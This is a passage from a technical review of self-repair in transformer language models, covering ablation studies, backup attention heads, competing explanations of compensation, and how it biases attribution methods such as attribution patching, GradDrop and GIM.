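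This shows how the effects of damage spread through the network, but not which components compensate for it. Garg and Beck therefore ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model. They did not remove the heads' outputs. Instead, they made each ablated head attend equally to the current position and all earlier ones. The table gives the accuracy on sequences with some numbers replaced by zeros, averaged over the ten layers in which they did this:

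| Numbers replaced | No heads ablated | Four heads | Six heads | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Garg and Beck conclude that recovery does not depend on any particular set of heads within a layer. But self-repair would also produce a small loss after an ablation. The ablated heads may have been helping, with later layers compensating for their absence. The average could also hide one layer whose heads matter a great deal, and a head that attends equally to all positions still passes on some information.

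The small models may not need much internal repair. In a sequence with a constant step, any two neighbouring numbers give the step, so the model can often work out the answer from the intact numbers. Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because the models had never seen damaged sequences, but they trained both models with 10 percent dropout. This internal damage during training may have made the models more tolerant.

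Training on damaged text can greatly increase this tolerance. Before further training, the 10-layer model's accuracy fell to 50 percent when about 40 percent of the numbers were wrong. After training on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, it fell to 50 percent only when about 90 percent were wrong. Accuracy on undamaged sequences fell only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. If damaged text helps cause self-repair, the same training should also make the model compensate more for ablated heads. Garg and Beck did not test this, and they describe recovery from damaged input as related to but distinct from self-repair.

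### Superposition

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause of the Hydra effect, but they do not explain how it would produce the effect or test whether it does.

Self-repair may arise from superposition, in which features have overlapping directions and interfere with one another. A component that writes one feature also writes a little of every feature with a similar direction, and later components may learn to cancel the unwanted part. Ablating the first component would then also remove the reason for the cancellation. This would explain some erasure, but it is less clear why superposition would make a later attention layer contribute more. Researchers could test the idea by training small models with different numbers of features per dimension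 and comparing how much they compensate for ablation.

### Iterative inference

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss, the residual stream contains a provisional guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Many components could then do similar work at different depths.

Suppose an early component adds a signal that a name should be copied, and several later heads can respond to it. The first of them copies the name, and its output also marks the task as complete, so the others stay inactive. If researchers ablate that head, the original signal is still present but that mark is missing. The next head capable of copying the name then does so, and it does not have to be a dedicated backup.

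The general idea has some support, since predictions tend to form gradually over many layers and a model can remain fairly accurate without its final layer. But this does not show that heads indicate when a task is complete, so Rushing and Nanda looked for heads that respond to their own output. They ran a model normally and recorded a head's output. Then they ran the model again on the same text, added the recorded output to the residual stream just before the head, and measured the head's direct effect.

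In GPT-2 medium, adding the output of attention head L21H1 to its own input reduced the head's direct effect. The researchers added the output at one, three and five times its normal strength, and the effect fell roughly in proportion. They call such heads self-repressing. This behavior is what one would expect of a head that contributes less when an earlier component has already made the same contribution.

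The fall may have other causes. Adding a large vector lengthens the residual stream, so normalization shrinks everything else the head receives. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would show how much this contributes to the fall. Rushing and Nanda also found self-reinforcing heads, whose direct effect increased, and heads that showed a mixture of both responses. They do not report how common each type is, so L21H1 shows that the behaviour exists but not that it is typical.

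The backup name movers provide more specific evidence, because they began to move names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the name movers' input. However, replacing the input also removed the output of every other component between the two groups, so the result does not establish that the name movers' output normally keeps the backups inactive. McDougall and colleagues traced the backups' attention to the name movers, but not to a specific signal.

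If many heads could take over unfinished work, most types of head should show self-repair. Rushing and Nanda therefore see evidence against the hypothesis in the apparent lack of repair for induction and previous-token heads, and in the complexity of the circuit around the S-inhibition heads. This evidence has weakened since 2024, because Gong and colleagues have found signs of repair for induction and S-inhibition heads.

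If each layer reduced the remaining error, as iterative inference proposes, it should remove mistakes more than other content. But a newer study by Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLP layers in gated models reduced the previous layer's output no more than they reduced output from an unrelated token. Iterative inference may therefore describe some attention heads but not how most layers interact.

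### Compensation as a side effect

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models had learned self-repair for its own sake. They became less sure after finding that normalization restores part of the logit simply because removing a head usually reduces the residual stream's norm.

Other kinds of repair could also result from the normal function of components. L10H7 in GPT-2 small makes predictions less overconfident on average, and it lowers a word's logit less when an ablation has already weakened the prediction. The backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, so they may exist for those cases. Neither explanation requires robustness to ablation to be useful to the model. Both also fit the view of Ahmad and colleagues that the response is already present in the intact model.

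Dam and Gopalakrishnan provide some of the best evidence that self-repair is a side effect, though for MLP layers rather than attention heads. An MLP layer normally damps the previous layer's output. When that output is missing, the damping stops, which partly compensates for the loss. When they trained small models of 51 million parameters whose gates could not become negative, damping fell to 32 percent of its usual level. These models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones, although only two training runs support that comparison.

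Most of the damping was therefore unnecessary for good predictions. Removing the negative gate values from an existing model did more harm, increasing the prediction loss of Qwen2.5-0.5B by 0.165 nats even after further training. This suggests that the other weights of a trained model adapt to the damping, or to something else the negative values do, even if a new model could predict well without them.

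Rushing and Nanda also suggest that some apparent repair might be an accidental side effect of the unusual internal states an ablation can create. No text would produce these states, and training never required the model to respond sensibly to them. But this cannot easily explain why Ahmad and colleagues still found compensation in their work on true and false statements, where they kept the core neurons within their natural range. The combination of one neuron's value with the rest of the network may still have been unusual, though much less so than after zeroing a whole layer.

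The side-effect explanation is hard to refute in general, because almost any ordinary function could compensate for something. Researchers can test it by naming a specific function and removing it, which is why the results on normalization and gates are stronger evidence than the suggestion about calibration.

### Order of appearance during training

In the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin studied, copying developed before suppression, so the models at first preferred the wrong name. The same early preference appeared in nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Accuracy fell below 50 percent in all nine, and the minimum averaged 27.7 percent.

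In two GPT-2 models that Stanford had trained separately, sensitivity to the repeated name developed before suppression of the wrong name. After 1,500 training steps, replacing the first MLP layer's output with its output for a sentence without the repeated name improved the name margin by 1.12 and 1.47 logits, while replacing the head that would later suppress the wrong name had almost no effect. At the end of training, replacing the suppressing heads reduced the margin by 1.93 and 1.51 logits. The two models used different heads for suppression.

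This order is consistent with the idea that suppression develops in response to copying and that self-repair by negative heads is a side effect of suppression. It does not prove this, because the training data could determine the order instead. Also, the suppressing heads in these experiments lower the wrong name's score, whereas the negative heads that repair the margin in GPT-2 small lower the right name's score.

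MLP damping developed more gradually. In OLMo-1B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that damping of the previous layer's output rose from 0.4 percent after 2 billion tokens to 30.4 percent after 3 trillion. Neighbouring layers began to cancel each other after about 33 to 129 billion tokens, depending on the measure. In Pythia, name movers and copy suppression heads appeared much earlier, after about 2 to 8 billion tokens. The models differ, but the gap makes it unlikely that all forms of compensation have a single origin in training.

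Neither Tigges and colleagues nor Dahiya and Blondin measured when backup heads begin to compensate. Measuring this would require ablating the name movers at a series of checkpoints and checking how the later heads respond each time. Rohweder and colleagues tracked compensation during training, but only between whole layers. Their results with toy transformers suggest that the structure of the data also affects compensation.

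### Which explanations fit together

Rushing and Nanda present iterative inference as a framework in which self-repair is a side effect. If several heads learn to perform a task because this improves ordinary predictions, one can take over when another is ablated, without having been trained to do so. Self-repair would also be a side effect of superposition if later components learned to cancel interference.

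The natural dropout hypothesis differs because it requires robustness itself to have helped during training. It conflicts with the view that all self-repair is a side effect, but each could be right about different mechanisms. Repair by normalization is almost certainly a side effect, and so, probably, is much of the damping in gated MLP layers. Backup heads are a better candidate for natural dropout, since when a name mover failed, training would push other heads to learn its task. Ordinary dropout and damaged text could also strengthen backup heads, and neither rules out iterative inference.

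Training checkpoints could help separate these explanations for backup heads. If natural dropout is the main cause, the backup head should begin to compensate after the main head has failed for a time. Under iterative inference, the backup head could compensate as soon as both heads can perform the task, even if neither has ever failed.

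## How self-repair biases ablation-based importance estimates

Researchers use ablation scores to rank components by how much they contribute to a prediction. Self-repair lowers these scores, and it lowers some more than others. Suppose a component has a direct effect of d on the right token's logit, and the rest of the network restores a fraction s of it after an ablation. The measured loss is then

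measured loss = (1 − s) × d

With d = 2 and s = 0.7, the logit falls by 0.6, less than a third of what the component had been contributing.

If s were the same everywhere, all scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would not change. But repair varies widely, even between heads in the same layer, and this can reverse the order of two heads:

| | Direct effect | Fraction repaired | Measured loss |
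|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Head A contributes two and a half times as much as head B, but ablation makes it look half as important. Ablation ranks head A below head B whenever the network repairs more than 60 percent of head A's contribution.

### Low scores for backups

Ablation also underestimates the importance of the component that does the repairing. Suppose a main head contributes 2 logits, and a backup contributes nothing while the main head works but 1.4 logits when the main head is ablated. Ablating the main head lowers the total by 0.6 logits, and ablating the backup changes nothing. Ablating both lowers the total by 2 logits, which is 1.4 more than the two separate effects combined.

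Gong and colleagues tested how well standard scores distinguish the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small from 133 other heads. They measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. The result was 60 percent for single ablation and between 58 and 67 percent for three gradient-based scores, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Even the best of these scores ranked few backups near the top. Its average precision, which is higher when backups are ranked first, was 0.098, compared with about 0.06 for a random order.

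Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that models may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Ablation studies would then keep missing the same kinds of component, which would distort the overall picture of how models work. This would be a more serious problem than missing a few components, which one could accept in a practical method.

### When the bias does little harm

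Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it might seem. A circuit study only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and a component with a large effect will usually pass even if its score is too low. If the study keeps every component whose measured loss is above a threshold t, a component stays in as long as

s < 1 − t/d

With a threshold of 0.1 logits, a head with a direct effect of 2 is excluded only if the network repairs at least 95 percent of that effect, while 33 percent repair is enough to exclude a head with an effect of 0.15. According to Rushing and Nanda, importance is so unevenly distributed that even a large proportional reduction rarely changes which components matter.

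They give two exceptions. Components near the threshold can end up on the wrong side of it if repair differs between them. Repair can also be complete, or even exceed the loss, on some narrow tasks or with some ablation methods. The second exception is serious because researchers usually study circuits on narrow tasks. On the name task, the three smallest Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested more than made up for the loss of their main name-copying heads. A search that kept only groups of heads whose removal lowers the margin would have rejected those heads.

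The argument also does not apply to backup heads, because their scores are close to zero from the start, whereas a main head's score can shrink a great deal and still be large.

### When ablation overstates importance

Ablation can also overestimate a component's importance. If later components do worse without the ablated component's output, s is negative. With d = 0.5 and s = −0.6, the measured loss is 0.8 logits. This downstream breakage, described earlier, is not always an error, because a head that supplies useful information to later heads is more important than its direct effect indicates.

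Ablation can overstate a component's importance by creating unusual internal states that later components may respond to erratically. A large loss could then mean that the replacement value disrupted the network, not that the network depended on the original value.

### Gradient-based estimates

Ablating every component separately is slow. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all components at once:

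estimated effect = gradient of the logit × change in the component's output

The gradient adds up the effects along all paths from a component to the output, including paths through later components that counteract it. If a head adds x to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, the gradient with respect to x is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The gradient-based estimate is therefore 70 percent smaller than the head's direct effect, as an ablation estimate would be.

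This is only true if the later component responds gradually. If a backup switches on only after a large change, the gradient would not reflect it, and the estimate would include the main head's whole direct effect.

Cancellation also magnifies small errors. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, it becomes −1.98 and the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found this kind of failure in practice. For two of the neurons that attribution patching underestimated most, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, while the median ratio among components with a direct effect was 0.77. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, the two high ratios mean that self-repair offset 81 and 92 percent of the direct effect. A third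 badly underestimated neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have come from something else, such as cancellation between two indirect paths.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to how later parts of the network respond. The curvature of the whole network's response, which a gradient ignores, was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction for this reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

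However, they define the error as the difference from the result of actually replacing the component's output. A perfect correction would therefore reproduce that result, including any bias from self-repair.

### Overrated components in small models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) compared gradient and ablation scores for the components of small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers and 20 components (16 heads and four MLP layers). Ye trained the models on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer ones. The gradient score was the size of the gradient for a component's weights, a cruder measure than attribution patching. The ablation score was the drop in accuracy after mean ablation.

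The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Among the ten sorting models, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting models, ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one model, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73 percent to zero.

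Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio of the joint loss to the average single loss. If the components worked independently, the natural prediction would be the sum of the single losses. Ye counted 35 overrated heads across the ten sorting models. If each joint ablation removed all of a model's overrated heads and nothing else, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum.

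The results also do not establish that the gradient was wrong about these components. Ye treats single ablation as the true measure of importance, but the joint ablation shows that single ablation greatly underrated them. The sorting models' accuracy fell by 25.4 points when Ye removed the two components the gradient had supposedly overrated most, and by 13.9 points when Ye removed the two it had underrated most. Bias in the ablation scores may therefore explain part of the low correlation.

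It is also unclear whether self-repair caused this pattern, because Ye did not measure how the remaining components responded. Ye counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. If several heads each supplied more support than the answer needs, accuracy would collapse once too many were removed, even if no other head changed its output.

Ye argues that simple algorithmic tasks should be the easiest case for gradients, so they would probably do worse on larger models. That is plausible but untested, and Ye leaves GPT-2 and LLaMA to future work. The problem does occur in language models. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and their backups together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations. But a language model handles many tasks with hundreds of heads, which may lead to a different kind of redundancy, so the figures of 0.27 and 14 should not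 be applied to language models.

### What importance means when the loss is repaired

If later components restore the whole logit, it is unclear whether the ablated component was unimportant or important but replaceable. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that produced it or with the components that would have compensated. They suggest looking to the theory of actual causation, which tries to define what counts as the cause of a particular event.

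Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The usual test for causation asks whether the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown. It would not have, so the test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, and Mueller identifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of it.

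Halpern solves this by letting the test hold other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. Researchers still use this definition, for example in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026).

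In a transformer, we hold other facts fixed by freezing the outputs of other components. In the toy network from the first section, a later part adds nothing until the main component fails. If we freeze the later part at 0 and ablate the main component, the output falls from 2 to 0. The main component therefore caused the output, even though an ordinary ablation would have left the output unchanged.

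The definition works less well for the erasing network, where the component adds 2 and the later part subtracts 2. If we freeze the later part at −2 and ablate the component, the output changes from 0 to −2. The definition therefore counts the component as a cause of the output being 0, although the output would have been 0 without it.

Halpern discusses a case with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the bodyguard counts as causing the victim's survival. Halpern agrees that this seems wrong. He suggests excluding comparisons with abnormal situations, such as the assassin adding the poison even though there is no antidote.

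This exclusion is hard to apply to models because a frozen backup is abnormal too, since it would normally have responded once the main head was gone. Chockler and Halpern note the same difficulty with the bottle example in *Responsibility and Blame*. Billy's aim is perfect, so a world in which he throws, Suzy doesn't and the bottle survives contradicts the story. A rule strict enough to exclude the erasing network could therefore exclude backups as well. For models, it is simpler to check what the later part was doing before the ablation.

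Chockler and Halpern also propose a degree of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 because one change, Billy not throwing, would make her throw decisive. Billy's responsibility is 0. When a candidate wins a vote 11–0, each voter's responsibility is 1/6. By this measure, a head with many possible replacements is less responsible for an output than an equally active head with none.

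These definitions need a yes-or-no outcome, which makes them awkward to apply to logits. In the GPT-2 small experiment by Gong and colleagues, the three name movers directly supplied 2.52 logits of the 2.57-logit margin between "Mary" and "John". With everything else frozen, removing them would leave "Mary" ahead by 0.05. Strictly, under these definitions, they did not cause the model to prefer "Mary", although they supplied almost the whole margin. Direct effects describe their contribution better than a yes-or-no answer.

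The right measure also depends on the question. An ordinary ablation includes the compensation, so it correctly predicts what happens if someone removes a component. But to explain how the intact model produced an answer, one has to exclude the compensation, because it did not happen in that run.

### Pruning and removing capabilities

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Ablation is a good guide to how much pruning one head would hurt performance, since the rest of the network will compensate in the pruned model too. But ablation scores each head with all the other heads still present. If two heads can replace each other, both get low scores, and a pruning method that uses those scores may remove both.

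Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, used ablation scores to decide which heads to prune from four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed close to normal at first, then fell sharply, dropping to half once 12 to 15 percent of the heads were removed. We would expect this pattern if the remaining heads compensated until too few were left, but it could also mean that the scores correctly identified the most dispensable heads. Mishra did not measure whether the remaining heads changed.

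Scores for single neurons were even less useful for predicting joint effects. Mishra ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons, and the model's predictions got worse for 90 percent of the groups. Yet in all 50 groups, the neurons' separate effects added up to an improvement. Mishra attributes this to effects that cancel each other, but the typical effect of one neuron was only about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, so measurement errors may have given the sums the wrong sign. The scores became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, whereas the effects of individual heads were large enough to measure.

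Important heads can fail even when pruning removes none of them. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 percent of the neurons in GPT-2, choosing them by the size of their weights. All 26 heads in the name circuit remained, but the name movers' contributions changed sign, which worsened the damage instead of repairing it. The model chose the right name only 17.7 percent of the time, yet it scored better on a standard measure of text prediction than a model with randomly pruned heads.

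Self-repair could also interfere with attempts to remove a capability, such as dangerous knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues list evaluating unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget something, among the practices that rely on ablation. Some indirect evidence comes from the name task in GPT-2 small, where removing the three name movers and their eight known backups left about half of the margin. Someone who tried to delete this ability by removing the heads with the largest contributions would have failed, even without further training to help the model recover.

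## Corrections that hold the rest of the network fixed

Some corrections for self-repair limit how the rest of the network responds to an ablation, or exclude that response from the calculation.

### Simple precautions

The easiest remedy is to report each component's direct effect next to its ablation result. This takes almost no extra compute, because a single ordinary run gives the direct effects of all components. If a head has a direct effect of 1.5 logits but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the gap suggests that something has compensated. The comparison doesn't help with a component that works only through others, because such a component has no direct effect, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

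Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping the ablated model closer to the internal states it reaches on real text. One way is to use mean or resample ablation instead of zero ablation, which tends to cause the most rescaling. This reduces only the part of self-repair that comes from normalization. Later layers can still compensate, since McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect using resample ablation.

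Another way is to freeze the normalization factor at its value from the intact run. The ablation result then includes the responses of later heads and MLP layers, but not rescaling. Whether this makes an estimate more accurate depends on what it is meant to measure. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Suppose the vector is (1, 0) and an intervention shortens it to (0.9, 0). The real output is still (1, 0), because the division undoes the change, and an ordinary gradient predicts this correctly. With the divisor frozen, the prediction is (0.9, 0). Kramár and colleagues count the difference of 0.1 as an error, but for someone studying self-repair it is the amount that rescaling restored.

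Even by their standard, freezing is more accurate when the replacement has the same length as the original but points in a different direction. For example, if (0, 1) replaces (1, 0), freezing correctly gives (0, 1), while the gradient predicts (1, 1). They expect this to matter when researchers replace the whole residual stream, and much less when they replace single heads or neurons.

### Freezing later components

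Freezing everything after the ablated component removes all self-repair, but it also removes influence that the component really had. Suppose a main head raises a logit by 1.0. A later MLP layer uses the head's output to add another 0.8, and a backup head adds 0.6 only when the main head is missing:

| | Intact model | Main head ablated, nothing frozen | Main head ablated, backup frozen | Main head ablated, everything frozen |
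|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main head | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP layer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Backup head | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Loss | | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With the rest of the network frozen, the loss is 1.0, exactly the main head's direct effect. This excludes the 0.8 that the MLP layer could supply only by using the head's output. An S-inhibition head, which works by changing where later heads attend, would score zero.

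The ordinary ablation gives an effect of 1.2 logits. This is close to the direct effect because the lost MLP contribution roughly offsets the 0.6 logits that the backup restores, so comparing the two effects doesn't reveal the repair.

Freezing only the backup gives 1.8, arguably the best measure of how much the intact model relied on the main head, but the researcher has to know which component is the backup. A real MLP layer may also use part of the head's output and erase another part, and freezing the layer stops both. Path patching, which Rushing and Nanda also suggest, gives finer control because the researcher chooses which routes through the network carry the change, but the researcher still has to decide which routes are legitimate.

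### GradDrop

Freezing different parts of a large model in turn for every component of interest would take a huge number of runs. Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop, which does something similar with gradients, in 2024 as part of AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching.

Attribution patching scores every component from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues use it as a first filter and then check the highest-ranked components with real interventions. This check exposes overrated components but can miss underrated ones, which may not rank high enough to be checked. They therefore designed AtP* to correct two causes of underrating.

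Gradients can underestimate the effect of changing a query or key when attention is saturated. If a head already puts almost all its weight on one token, a tiny change in a score barely affects the weights, even if a large change would redirect the head. AtP* recalculates the softmax with the replaced query or key and uses gradients only for what follows. This makes the estimate more accurate, but it does not remove self-repair by softmax, because the recalculated weights include the redistribution of attention.

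The second cause is cancellation between paths, which GradDrop addresses. In a model with L layers, it repeats the backward pass L times, each time setting the gradient through one layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to freezing that layer. The score is

score = 1/(L − 1) × sum over layers of |change in output · gradient with that layer blocked|

and researchers average it over pairs of prompts. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

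In the earlier example, a component has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, which the gradient overstates as −1.98. Attribution patching therefore gives 0.02 instead of the true total of 0.2. If the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer gives 2, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is (2 + 0.2)/11 = 0.2.

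The exact match with the total effect is a coincidence. In a 32-layer model the score would be 0.08, because more of the passes leave the cancellation in place. If the gradient had been exact, the 12-layer score would be 0.36, above the total effect but far below the direct effect. GradDrop is therefore better suited to ranking components than to measuring them, and Kramár and colleagues tested only the rankings. The formula also takes absolute values, so it can't distinguish a head that raises the right answer from one that lowers it.

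GradDrop requires L extra backward passes, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, Pythia-12B was prompted to name the country Barcelona is in, and the replacement outputs came from a prompt about Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had underrated most. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction.

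In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, GradDrop either reduced the number of missed components or left it unchanged. Only a small minority of components were missed, however, and the extra passes sometimes used more compute than they saved. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for single pairs of prompts but not for larger sets.

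They also judged success by agreement with ordinary interventions, in which the rest of the network can compensate. They acknowledge that self-repair could therefore hide components that their tests would not count as missed. They expect GradDrop to help somewhat, since one of its passes blocks the layer that compensates, but they did not measure this.

### GIM

Edin and colleagues designed their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), specifically to deal with interactions such as self-repair. It scores the connections between components, called edges. For an edge from component i to component j, the score is

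importance = (output of i − output of i on the other prompt) · gradient with respect to the input of j

GIM leaves this formula and both forward passes unchanged. It stores each normalization factor during the forward pass on the original prompt, then makes three changes during the backward pass.

GIM's first change is to the softmax. It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recalculates the weights, and uses these flatter weights to compute the gradient. In the earlier example, the weights on "football", "goalkeeper" and the comma change from 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.13. Because the comma now has more weight, the gradient for the score of "football" rises from about 0.02 to 0.05 (or 0.03 including the factor of 1/2 that the temperature adds to the derivative).

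This change targets self-repair by softmax redistribution. It approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together, and in tests on Llama 3.2 1B it came closer to that effect than the ordinary gradient did. Edin and colleagues found it by experiment and call it naive because it assumes that an intervention always affects all the interacting scores. They chose the temperature of 2 using one model and two datasets. The best temperature differed for other combinations of model and dataset, and very high temperatures made the results worse.

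The second change addresses self-repair caused by normalization. GIM treats every normalization factor as a constant and divides the gradient by its stored value, so the rescaling that would follow a component's removal does not lower that component's score.

The third change corrects double counting. Suppose an input of 3 becomes a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product by 180. The gradient estimate adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, which gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360. GIM divides the gradient by 2 wherever the network multiplies two values that can both depend on the same input: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two inputs of a gated MLP neuron. But if a component affects only the query, the ordinary gradient estimate is already correct at 180, and halving it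 gives 90. Edin and colleagues accept that the correction is too coarse in such cases.

Halving should weaken some forms of self-repair, though it does not target any of them. When a name mover makes a negative head attend to "Mary", the influence passes through two products, query by key and attention weight by value. GIM halves the influence at each product, so it counts only a quarter of it. If the negative head cancels 70 percent of the name mover's effect, the ordinary gradient gives the name mover 30 percent of its direct effect, while GIM would give it 82.5 percent, ignoring GIM's other two changes. GIM also reduces the helpful influence of S-inhibition heads by the same factor. Because it reduces helpful indirect effects as well as harmful ones, it has a milder version of the problem with freezing everything.

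### Circuit-localization results

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, replaces the rest with their values on a different prompt, and measures how well the resulting circuit performs:

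faithfulness = (circuit's margin − margin with all edges replaced) / (full model's margin − margin with all edges replaced)

The margin is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The main score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can outperform the full model. The table compares GIM with ordinary attribution patching and with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the two prompts:

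| Task and model | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| Name task, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
| Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Average of all 11 combinations | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

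GIM's advantage disappears on the benchmark's other score, which measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so lower is better. GIM and integrated gradients both average 0.07, and attribution patching averages 0.08. This score ranks edges by absolute value, so a method gains nothing from distinguishing edges that help from edges that hurt. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at making that distinction. They object to this score because it penalizes a method for correctly finding components that make the right answer less likely. But the main score also has a drawback for explaining how a model works, because leaving out negative heads can raise it even though they are part of the model.

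It is also doubtful how much of GIM's success comes from correcting self-repair. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn, using a cheaper test in which the method scores input tokens instead of edges. They measured how much the output changed after they replaced the highest-scoring tokens (more is better) or the lowest-scoring ones (less is better). These are averages of their published results for five models and six datasets:

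| Version | Highest-scoring tokens replaced | Lowest-scoring tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax change, which addresses the form of self-repair that Edin and colleagues discovered, made little difference on average. Freezing normalization made a much larger difference, as did halving, which corrects a different error. The relative sizes of these effects could differ for edges.

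### Predicting an ablation or correcting for repair

Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and GIM correct only for nonlinearity close to the component, and so miss the main source of error, which is how the later network responds. This is a serious objection if the aim is to predict the effect of a single ablation. GIM has a different aim, and the benchmark gives some evidence that the difference matters. Replacing each edge individually, with no approximation, scored slightly better than GIM on the name task in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 2.24). In Qwen 2.5 it scored much worse than GIM on both the name task (1.21 against 2.02) and multiple choice (0.85 against 2.47). Perfect predictions of single replacements would therefore not have produced the best circuits in Qwen 2.5.

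Newer corrections also differ in what they try to match. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backward through the network and keeps its total the same at every layer. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) measures the effect of actually replacing a small number of components, then uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the estimates for the others. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the error on single prompts by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. But the exact measurements come from ordinary single replacements, so the corrected estimates still include the effects of any self-repair.

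### Silent backups

None of these methods can find a backup that does nothing in the intact model. In the example with the main head and the MLP layer, the backup's direct effect is 0, and ablating it changes nothing, whether or not the rest of the network is frozen. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in the backup's output, so if the backup also outputs 0 on the other prompt, the result is 0. GradDrop then averages zeros, and GIM has no signal to strengthen. Similarly, within a single attention head, if "football" and "goalkeeper" receive all the attention and have identical effects, the gradient for either score is zero at any temperature.

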